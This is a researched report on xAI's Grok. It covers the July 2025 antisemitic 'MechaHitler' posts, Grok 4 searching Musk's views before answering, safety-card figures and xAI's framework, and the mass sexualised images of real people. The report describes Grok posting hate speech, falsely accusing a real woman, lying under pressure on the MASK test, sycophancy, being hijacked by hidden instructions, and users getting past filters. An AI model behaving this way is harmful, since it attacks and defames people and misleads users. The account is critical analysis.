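xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This made xAI more open than most of its rivals. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) found that, of the major AI companies it checked, only xAI and Anthropic had made their system prompts public.

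That month, Grok also posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of 6 million Jews killed in the Holocaust. This was a warning sign two months before the antisemitic posts in July.

### The July posts

Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for weeks. In June he accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that Grok was correct. On 21 June Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

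Over the next few days xAI changed the published prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. NPR dates the change to Sunday 6 July, while Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI capabilities, told Fortune (2025) that it came on Monday. The previous version, from two months earlier, was milder and warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

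xAI made another change at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and this one was not public. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's later statement at length. According to xAI, an update to code "upstream" of the Grok account accidentally brought back a set of old instructions.

Grok's best-known replies on 8 July were about an account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, which had called children killed by floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok used the surname to attack Jews. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and in another reply it endorsed sending people to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

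Grok had also claimed that a woman in a screenshot owned the Steinberg account, and so publicly accused a real person, probably wrongly, of celebrating children's deaths. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, and the woman seemed to have no connection with the account.

xAI said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and immediately began to investigate. But it also said the update was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 pm Pacific time. If xAI's "morning" was also Pacific time, it let Grok keep posting for at least three hours after it knew something was wrong.

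That evening, a post on the Grok account said that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that xAI did not specify what it had changed. Such a filter is an obvious precaution for an account that publishes without human review. Either xAI had no filter before 8 July, or its filter failed to block posts that praised Hitler by name.

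### Testing xAI's explanation

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This was partly true, since neo-Nazi accounts had goaded it, but Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without such prompting.

xAI gave a fuller explanation late on 11 July. It had run ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matter, and had traced the behaviour to three of the old instructions:

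- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
- It should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to match the earlier posts in a thread even when they contained hate speech. This explanation is plausible, because a model instructed to match the tone of a thread full of antisemitic jokes will tend to produce another one.

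The timing also supports xAI's account. The published line about politically incorrect claims had been in use for at least a day before the posts of 8 July. It was also in the prompt of xAI's next model, Grok 4, which launched on 9 July, apparently without similar posts. Many observers, including Willison at first, suspected that this line had caused the posts. It may have made them worse, but it was probably not enough to cause them by itself.

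Outsiders could not check the rest of the explanation. Willison noticed that the line about offending people who are politically correct did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. This may be because the instructions were old and xAI had stopped using them before it began publishing prompts in May. But they were live for 16 hours in July and the public repository still did not include them, even though xAI had promised in May to show the public what it was telling Grok. Willison pointed out that xAI updated the repository by hand and recommended automatic updates whenever a new prompt goes live.

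The old instructions also seem to have bypassed xAI's other promise from May, that no employee could change the prompt without review. In its account, xAI described the July change as a code update with an unintended effect but did not say whether anyone had reviewed it. Reviewing edits to the prompt file is of little use if other code can also add instructions.

Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, quotes a more basic objection from the programmer Ian Bicking. Bicking thought it credulous to blame the system prompt, because small prompt changes do not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, Bicking argued, this showed that xAI took a much looser approach to safety than its competitors.

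xAI's experiments do not answer this. Suppose that removing the three lines stopped the antisemitic replies. That would show that Grok needed those lines to misbehave on that day. It would not show that another company's model would have misbehaved with the same lines, and training is supposed to make a model refuse such requests even under a badly written prompt. xAI could have helped its case by publishing the experiments, or by running the same instructions on rival models.

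xAI blamed Grok's instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Musk undercut that account within a day. On 12 July he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. In a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he said hours of work on the prompt had failed because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

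These statements are at least partly compatible. xAI was explaining what had triggered the posts, and Musk was explaining why Grok was hard to steer in general. But if a few lines of text could push the model from one extreme to the other, the model was part of the problem, as Bicking had argued. It is unclear whether xAI had trained Grok on any of the statements Musk collected in June. There was little time to do so before 8 July, and xAI publishes little about its training data.

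Tests by the New York Times, which The Decoder summarises, indicate roughly how much prompts can change Grok's answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, mainly those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. After the 6 July change, it also reversed its answer on political violence, associating the left with more incidents since 2016. Prompts therefore shift answers much more on some subjects than on others, which suggests that training still limits their effect.

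xAI removed the old code, said it had rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse, and published the new prompt. The revised text told Grok to treat X users as well as the media as biased, a sensible response to a fault that had made it copy other people's posts. It still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now required empirical evidence for them. xAI had fixed the trigger without giving up the political aim that Musk had set for Grok.

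### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Within two days, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict? One word answer only." According to Gizmodo, Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" and answered "Israel".

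Willison (2025), in *Grok: searching X for “from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)”*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt, but it was not consistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

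Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, and the description of its search tool did not mention him. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when a user asked for its opinion, it searched for his. Willison thought there was a good chance this was unintended. The effect of the question's wording supports his guess, because a hidden instruction to follow Musk's views on Israel should have applied to both versions.

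On 15 July xAI confirmed most of this. The company said that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, to align itself with the company. xAI had also found that when someone asked Grok for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the internet, found the viral posts from the week before and answered "MechaHitler".

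xAI dealt with both by adding to the prompt. It told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. A developer's note in the prompt went further. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it described the old behaviour as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. Here xAI openly treated the prompt as a temporary repair for a fault in the model, which it had been unwilling to do when it explained the Hitler posts.

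The public evidence for the Musk searches is a small number of conversations, so nobody outside xAI knows how often they happened. Unlike in the February incident, when an employee had to write an instruction to protect Musk, the model favoured his views in July without one.

### How Grok compares with other chatbots

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, later tested whether Grok was unusual. Its report, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), covers more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. The researchers tested three kinds of content, which they called anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist. For each, they used survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images. Human and AI evaluators graded the answers. JNS, a Jewish news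 service, reports that a model scored higher if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why, and lower if it complied.

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 80 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini (Google) | 49 |
| Llama (Meta) | 31 |
| Grok (xAI) | 21 |

Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’ of Our Time* (2026) reports that Grok scored perfectly on survey questions about anti-Jewish bias and almost perfectly on those about anti-Zionist bias, but scored zero on 5 of the 15 tests. If the overall score is a simple average, those two survey results account for nearly two thirds of Grok's points, and it averaged only about 9 on the other 13 tests. Grok could reject an antisemitic statement when asked about it directly, but often failed to do so when the same idea came up in a longer conversation or a document. Replying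 to a thread on X is much more like those cases than like answering a direct question.

The index has limits as evidence about the July posts. It measures how well a model recognises and rebuts hateful ideas, so a chatbot loses points for summarising an antisemitic document without comment, even if it adds no hateful content of its own. ADL's anti-Zionist category is also more open to dispute than classic claims about Jewish control of banks. ADL tested chats, while xAI keeps a separate prompt for Grok's account on X.

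ADL's earlier study, *Generating Hate* (2025), shows how much the method matters. Researchers asked each of four models, not including Grok, 8,600 times how far it agreed with various statements. Llama showed the most bias overall, but GPT and Claude showed the most anti-Israel bias. In the 2026 index, Claude performed best, and ADL called it exceptional at countering anti-Zionist theories. Both the models and the questions had changed by then. The older method is close to the survey format in which Grok later did best, so it might have missed most of Grok's weaknesses.

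The 2026 results also show that Bicking overstated the contrast with other companies. ADL found that every model it tested had gaps, and that some wrote antisemitic material in response to fairly simple requests, such as one for a YouTube script. But Grok ranked last, which supports Bicking's main point that xAI's safeguards were weaker than its competitors'.

### What regulators did

Turkey acted first, though not over antisemitism. On 9 July 2025 an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's content after the authorities said it had insulted President Erdogan, Mustafa Kemal Ataturk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

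Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate X. Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025) reports that the Commission was in touch with the company by 10 July. The article wrongly dates Grok's statements casting doubt on the Holocaust to that week instead of May. The Commission could act under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. These duties apply to X as a social network, so the Commission could ask about Grok's posts without first deciding how to regulate the model behind them.

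On 19 September the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok, including questions on the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission text published by IT-Online. It contacted X again in November, after Grok allegedly denied that the Nazis had used gas for mass murder. A spokesperson called the output "appalling" (Newman, 2025, *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports*). xAI had described the July posts as an isolated incident, but Grok had cast doubt on the Holocaust in May and, if the reports were accurate, made a worse claim about it in November.

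The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data, none of which involved Grok. On 26 January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks before building it into the platform. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) concentrates on sexualised images, but the duty to assess illegal content in advance also applies to hate speech.

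French prosecutors pursued a criminal investigation, since Holocaust denial is illegal in France. They added Grok's output to an existing investigation into X's algorithms, and police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists Holocaust denial among the subjects of the inquiry. Musk, who had called the original investigation politically motivated, did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place X, xAI and Musk under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

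The EU case was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had by then filed three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which mentioned Grok as a possible risk. Vergnolle, who has studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, argues that X should have assessed Grok either as part of X or as a related system. X might be able to defend leaving out the separate Grok app, but that defence is much weaker for the @grok account, which replies publicly to users on X and drew on their posts when it praised Hitler.

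## Grok 4's release without a safety report

On 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI released Grok 4 with benchmark scores but no model card. It published a card six weeks later, on 20 August, together with a safety framework it had promised for May. The card showed that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on tests of practical virology. xAI has published cards for at least six later models, including one that it released even though the model exceeded xAI's own limit for dishonesty.

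### The launch and its critics

Musk introduced Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that he called the model "better than Ph.D. level" and that nobody on his team mentioned the antisemitic posts. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI used more than ten times as much computing to train Grok 4 as to train its predecessor, so safety tests of the older model would have been a poor guide to the new one. xAI had not published a safety report for earlier versions of Grok either.

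Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI had handled safety in a "completely irresponsible" way. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and a break from the practices of other major labs. Both work for xAI's competitors, so their tone should be treated with caution, but anyone could check that there was no report. Willison, who does not work for a rival lab, also complained about its absence and said that xAI needed to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok.

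Marks's comparison was slightly too generous to other labs. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their model cards. But most leading labs had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models, and xAI would not tell Nolan whether a card for Grok 4 existed.

xAI's defence came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and advises xAI. Hendrycks wrote on X that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

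That answers the charge that xAI had done no testing, but not Marks's questions about which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly and whether the results "would seem to necessitate additional safeguards". A test can miss a dangerous ability if the questions are too easy or the testers don't push the model hard enough. A company can also run good tests, get an alarming result and launch anyway. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility without seeing the methods and the scores.

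### What the August card showed

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names biology as the company's area of highest concern. The table compares Grok 4's scores with those of human experts and with the example limits xAI suggested in a draft framework in February. A higher score means a more dangerous model.

| Test | Grok 4 | Human experts | Example limit in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60% | 22% | 15% |
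| Finding mistakes in biology lab protocols | 47% | 38% | 20% |
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 87% | 61% | 65% |
| Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | 79% | Not given | 50% |
| Hacking challenges | 43% | Not given | 30% |
| Lying under pressure | 43% | Not applicable | 50% |

Grok 4 exceeded all of the draft's example limits except the one for lying. However, xAI ran the biology and hacking tests with safeguards removed, and the draft did not make clear whether its limits applied before or after safeguards, so those results may not have breached them. High scores on knowledge tests also don't prove that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon. Still, a model that does nearly three times as well as specialists at troubleshooting virology needs strong safeguards, and people had been using Grok 4 for six weeks before xAI disclosed that result.

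xAI said it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons in response, but not when. It also didn't say whether it had tested Grok 4 before the launch. It did say so in the cards for its next two models, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The August card is therefore consistent with what Hendrycks said but doesn't confirm it.

In xAI's tests, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests, and at most 1% when testers tried to trick it. It did worse as an agent, carrying out 14% of harmful multi-step tasks.

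These figures describe Grok 4 as it was in August, not at its July launch. xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers" and credited much of the improvement to safety instructions in the system prompt. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post from early September, reports that xAI had apparently added those instructions in late August. The post also found that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch. In January 2026, *AI Risk Assessment* from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, still rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable".

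xAI had also said its refusal figures covered prompts in six languages, but in November it admitted that an error had limited the results in its earlier model cards to the English prompts.

According to AI Lab Watch, the first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of Grok 4's hacking skills. xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing it or changing the card's date, but kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found those skills to be below a human professional's. The reason for this change is less clear, and it may be innocent. The institute may have objected to the wording, for example. But the name was the only detail that let readers judge how much the outside test was worth.

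### A framework three months late

xAI published a first draft of its *Risk Management Framework* on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit that the Seoul signatories had set as their deadline, and promised an update within three months.

The draft did not set the thresholds that the Seoul text required. In a second version, dated 20 February, xAI wrote that it would set its thresholds for malicious use "in a future version", and most of the numbers in that version were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The draft applied only to models "not currently in development", which may have excluded Grok 4. Even counting from the second version, the update was due by 20 May, but xAI did not publish it until 20 August.

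In the final *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI dropped the draft's example limits for biology and hacking and set two thresholds:

- A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.
- It should lie less than half the time on a public honesty test called MASK.

xAI did not report a result for the first threshold in the Grok 4 card. Its general refusal scores suggest that Grok 4 would have met it in August, but they came from a different set of questions. The framework also doesn't specify whether the limit applies when users try to get around the safeguards, which is when it matters most.

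MASK has 1,000 questions. The testers first put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie. In one, it plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask for the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The first answer counts as a lie if the model's belief is consistent and the answer contradicts that belief. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, even with an instruction in its system prompt to be honest.

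A 50% limit on lying is very loose, especially since a model that doesn't lie on a question may have evaded it, refused to answer or had no consistent belief. AI Lab Watch gives the example of Grok 2, which lied on 63% of questions and was honest on only 14%.

A more serious objection is that xAI uses MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model, which the test doesn't measure. A model that follows a misleading marketing script is too ready to follow instructions, while the worry about loss of control is that a model might pursue its own aims while appearing to behave. Such a model could do very well on MASK. The test is still useful for customers who want to know whether a chatbot will mislead them. Hendrycks co-wrote both MASK and the virology test, which may help explain why xAI chose them.

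The framework's security claims were also doubtful. xAI wrote that its precautions were enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. AI Lab Watch points out that on the same day, the press reported that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository.

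### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

xAI called its two thresholds "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which sounds like a condition for release. But in the framework's last section it wrote that it would "balance various factors" when deciding whether to deploy a model, and that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. The February draft contained a similar exception, but also stated that safeguards were adequate "only if" the model's scores were within the thresholds. xAI removed that sentence. Under the final version, no score obliges the company to delay a model, add safeguards or even explain itself.

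A threshold that a company can set aside at its own discretion does little to fulfil the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high. Some flexibility is defensible, because benchmarks are crude and a company that followed a bad one rigidly could hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one. xAI's example was a model with strong hacking skills that might do more good than harm in the hands of trusted defenders. xAI could have kept that flexibility and still named who may approve an exception and required a public justification.

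Within about a week, xAI used this discretion to release Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that had a 71.9% dishonesty rate on MASK. To its credit, xAI published the score, but it did not acknowledge that the score exceeded the limit. It argued in the model card that the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The threshold has no exception for either reason. The first argument is reasonable, but the second fits poorly with xAI's remark in the same card that people could use the model for general chat.

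### Reports on later models

| Model | Available to the public | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | By 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | By 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026, revised 20 July |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None linked in the announcement |

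Grok 4.1 barely met the honesty limit. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version that reasons before answering lied 49% of the time, and the faster version 46%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the first figure is:

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The result is therefore too close to 50% to show which side of the limit the model is really on. Grok 4.1 was also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to go along with a user's mistaken suggestion. Its rate on the sycophancy test was about 20%, up from 7% for Grok 4.

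The same card gives the first figures directly relevant to the biology and chemistry threshold. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions, which is within the limit of 1 in 20. When testers added hidden instructions to get past the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The model itself might have refused some of those questions, so these are not the rates at which it would have answered them. Still, whether xAI meets the threshold could depend on whether the threshold covers deliberate attacks.

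xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is broader. It adds an automated audit, in which software builds scenarios that tempt the model to help with misuse or sabotage its operator. xAI also gave unnamed outside testers an early version, though it didn't publish their findings. The rate of lying fell to 27%, but on a modified version of MASK. xAI compared this with the 43% from Grok 4's original card, so it apparently had not run the older model on the new version of the test.

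Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4 on other tests. Hidden instructions hijacked it in 33% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4, and it carried out 30% of harmful multi-step tasks, compared with 14%. xAI did not print the older figures beside the new ones, so readers had to compare the two model cards to see the change. Differences in the test set-up may explain part of it. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models, but it did not discuss the rise in successful hijacking, which is a serious weakness in a chatbot that reads strangers' posts on X.

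By the summer of 2026, xAI was using its model cards partly as advertising. In the first version of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), xAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to describe the model's capabilities, and put some ten pages of coding, office and research benchmarks before the first safety results. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the release on 9 July, five days before the date on the card. The card was too late for California's SB 53, unless xAI had met the requirement in another document or the model fell below the law's computing threshold.

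Grok 4.5 did fairly well on xAI's refusal tests, complying with 0.73% of forbidden requests under attack. But it scored 65.5% on the virology test, higher than Grok 4, and xAI described its knowledge of biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold alongside the scores. The card has no equivalent of the previous card's automated audit.

xAI also had to correct a misleading comparison. In the first version, Grok 4.5 came top on a test of exploiting known software flaws, with 80.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero because it had refused to take part. In the revision of 20 July, xAI used Anthropic's own figure of 78.1% for Opus and added two stronger models, which moved Grok 4.5 to third. The revision seems to have introduced a new mistake, because the scores for a web-search test are identical to those for an unrelated database test.

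xAI published the model card for Grok 4.6 on time. The card is dated 12 August 2026, the same day as SiliconANGLE's article on the release, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Five days later, xAI corrected its results on hacking, self-harm and honesty, and listed the changes in the revised *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The public list of corrections is an improvement on the unannounced edit of August 2025, but errors in three safety tests suggest that xAI rushed the report.

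Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, with a new, larger base model. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) has two paragraphs on safety. In them, xAI calls Grok 4.7 the strongest model it has tested on refusals and reports that the model let through 3.3% of risky hacking requests. The announcement has no honesty score and no link to a model card. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models, but it is unclear whether it has published one for Grok 4.7.

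xAI has also rewritten its framework twice. It dated the first new version 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, and used the law's definition of catastrophic risk. In the version of 30 June 2026, it followed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and covered harmful manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control. As at Meta, the timing suggests that regulation did more than voluntary promises to improve the company's policies.

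### Safety staff and a lawsuit

Few people at xAI worked on safety when it released Grok 4. In September 2025, AI Lab Watch wrote that "only a few" did, and argued that the company lacked the capacity for anything but simple safeguards. In January 2026, CNN reported that three people who had worked on the small safety team had announced that they were leaving. They gave no reasons, so their departures are not evidence of a dispute, but losing three people would matter to a team that small.

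In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who had worked on the later stages of Grok's training, sued in a California state court, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, summarises the complaint. Kim says he warned the company's leaders that Grok's weak safeguards could lead it to discriminate and to spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders.

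Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk. He accuses Ba of opposing safety measures and retaliating against employees who wanted stronger ones. xAI and SpaceX had not publicly responded when Mullick's article appeared on 11 June. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

In its August framework, xAI promised that employees could report breaches anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". If Kim's account is right, the company broke that policy within weeks of publishing it. Kim's planned presentation and xAI's internal record of why it dismissed him would be much better evidence than the complaint alone.

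## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Six weeks after xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, X users were using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly on X. Two outside groups estimated that it produced 1.8 million and about 3 million of these images in under two weeks. xAI restricted the feature in stages and blamed users for abusing it. At least three US states are now suing, and New Mexico alleges that the company's managers ignored warnings from staff.

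### How the images spread

Grok makes images on X much as it writes replies. When a user tags it under someone's photograph to ask for an edit, it posts the altered version in the same public thread, whether or not the person pictured has agreed.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. Of the replies that tagged Grok, 97.5% were to somebody else's post. That figure covers every kind of request, but it indicates how routinely people used Grok on other people's posts. Only 6% of the images in a second sample showed public figures, so most of the people shown were probably private individuals.

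Isolated cases of Grok making sexualised images of real people had appeared since May 2025. According to Virginia's lawsuit, as summarised in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), in December xAI gave all users the tools to generate and edit images. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

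This surge has been linked to Musk's post. But Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* dates the feature's launch to 29 December, almost the same time as the post, so the daily counts can't be used to separate the effects of the two.

### How many images there were

Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images Grok posted in the first week of January. One model identified images of women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, sexualised women.

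The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million or so that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts, from which one can work out the margin of error:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 20,000)

Here p is the share of the sample in a category, and the formula gives a 95% range.

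| Category | Count in sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3.00 million | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Those that appeared to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | About 19,000 to 28,000 |

These ranges cover only random sampling error, and CCDH's choice of what to count matters more. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH included photorealistic images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit ones. It also did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people Grok had invented, and the 3 million is not a count of victims.

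Engadget also advises some caution because CCDH used an AI tool to classify the images. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson described the sample as manually reviewed. Both statements could be true if staff checked the tool's classifications.

The number of children is less certain than the margin of error suggests. Bouchaud also examined 20,000 images, from a period that overlapped with only the start of the surge. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing. That is less than a third of CCDH's count from a sample of the same size. Chance can't explain the gap, but different dates and definitions might.

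Vergnolle writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates CCDH's finding. CCDH gave 23,000 as a central estimate, not a minimum, and judged the images by appearance rather than against a legal definition. Bouchaud's lower rate would still mean thousands of sexualised images of apparent minors if it held for all 4.6 million images. Neither total includes what people made privately on Grok's app and website.

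### What xAI said and did

The company's first reactions were dismissive. On 2 January Musk laughed online at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini, and xAI answered reporters with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". X was already treating the problem as misconduct by users, saying it removed illegal content and that anyone who used Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

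On 8 January X stopped the Grok account from making images for people who did not pay. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images. But non-subscribers could still alter photographs with a separate editing button on X, or on Grok's app and website. Virginia argues that the limit "simply made that generation profitable".

On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His denial did not cover images of children in swimwear or underwear, which CCDH had also counted. Later that day X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

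The new rule partly worked. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok had mostly stopped producing bikini images on X but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 images in CCDH's sample that appeared to show children were still public on 15 January. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had deleted the posts, according to Engadget.

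In March xAI restricted image generation on the app and website to subscribers. Three months later, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of prominent women (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). xAI removed the links WIRED had found. It apparently could recognise such images once somebody pointed them out, but was not reliably finding them itself.

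xAI then turned to the courts. In July it sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. In a November statement, which Silverman (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company said that people had made such material by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had "acted promptly" to tighten them.

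The explanation may hold for some of the most explicit images, because Virginia also alleges that users openly traded methods for getting around Grok's limits. But it doesn't account for the large number of sexualised images on X. Even by the lower estimate, about two in five of the images Grok posted there sexualised women, far too many to blame on a few determined users. As for promptness, X took eight days after Musk's post to impose its first limit and another six to restrict subscribers.

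### Official action

| Authority | What it did in 2026 | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after X announced new safeguards |
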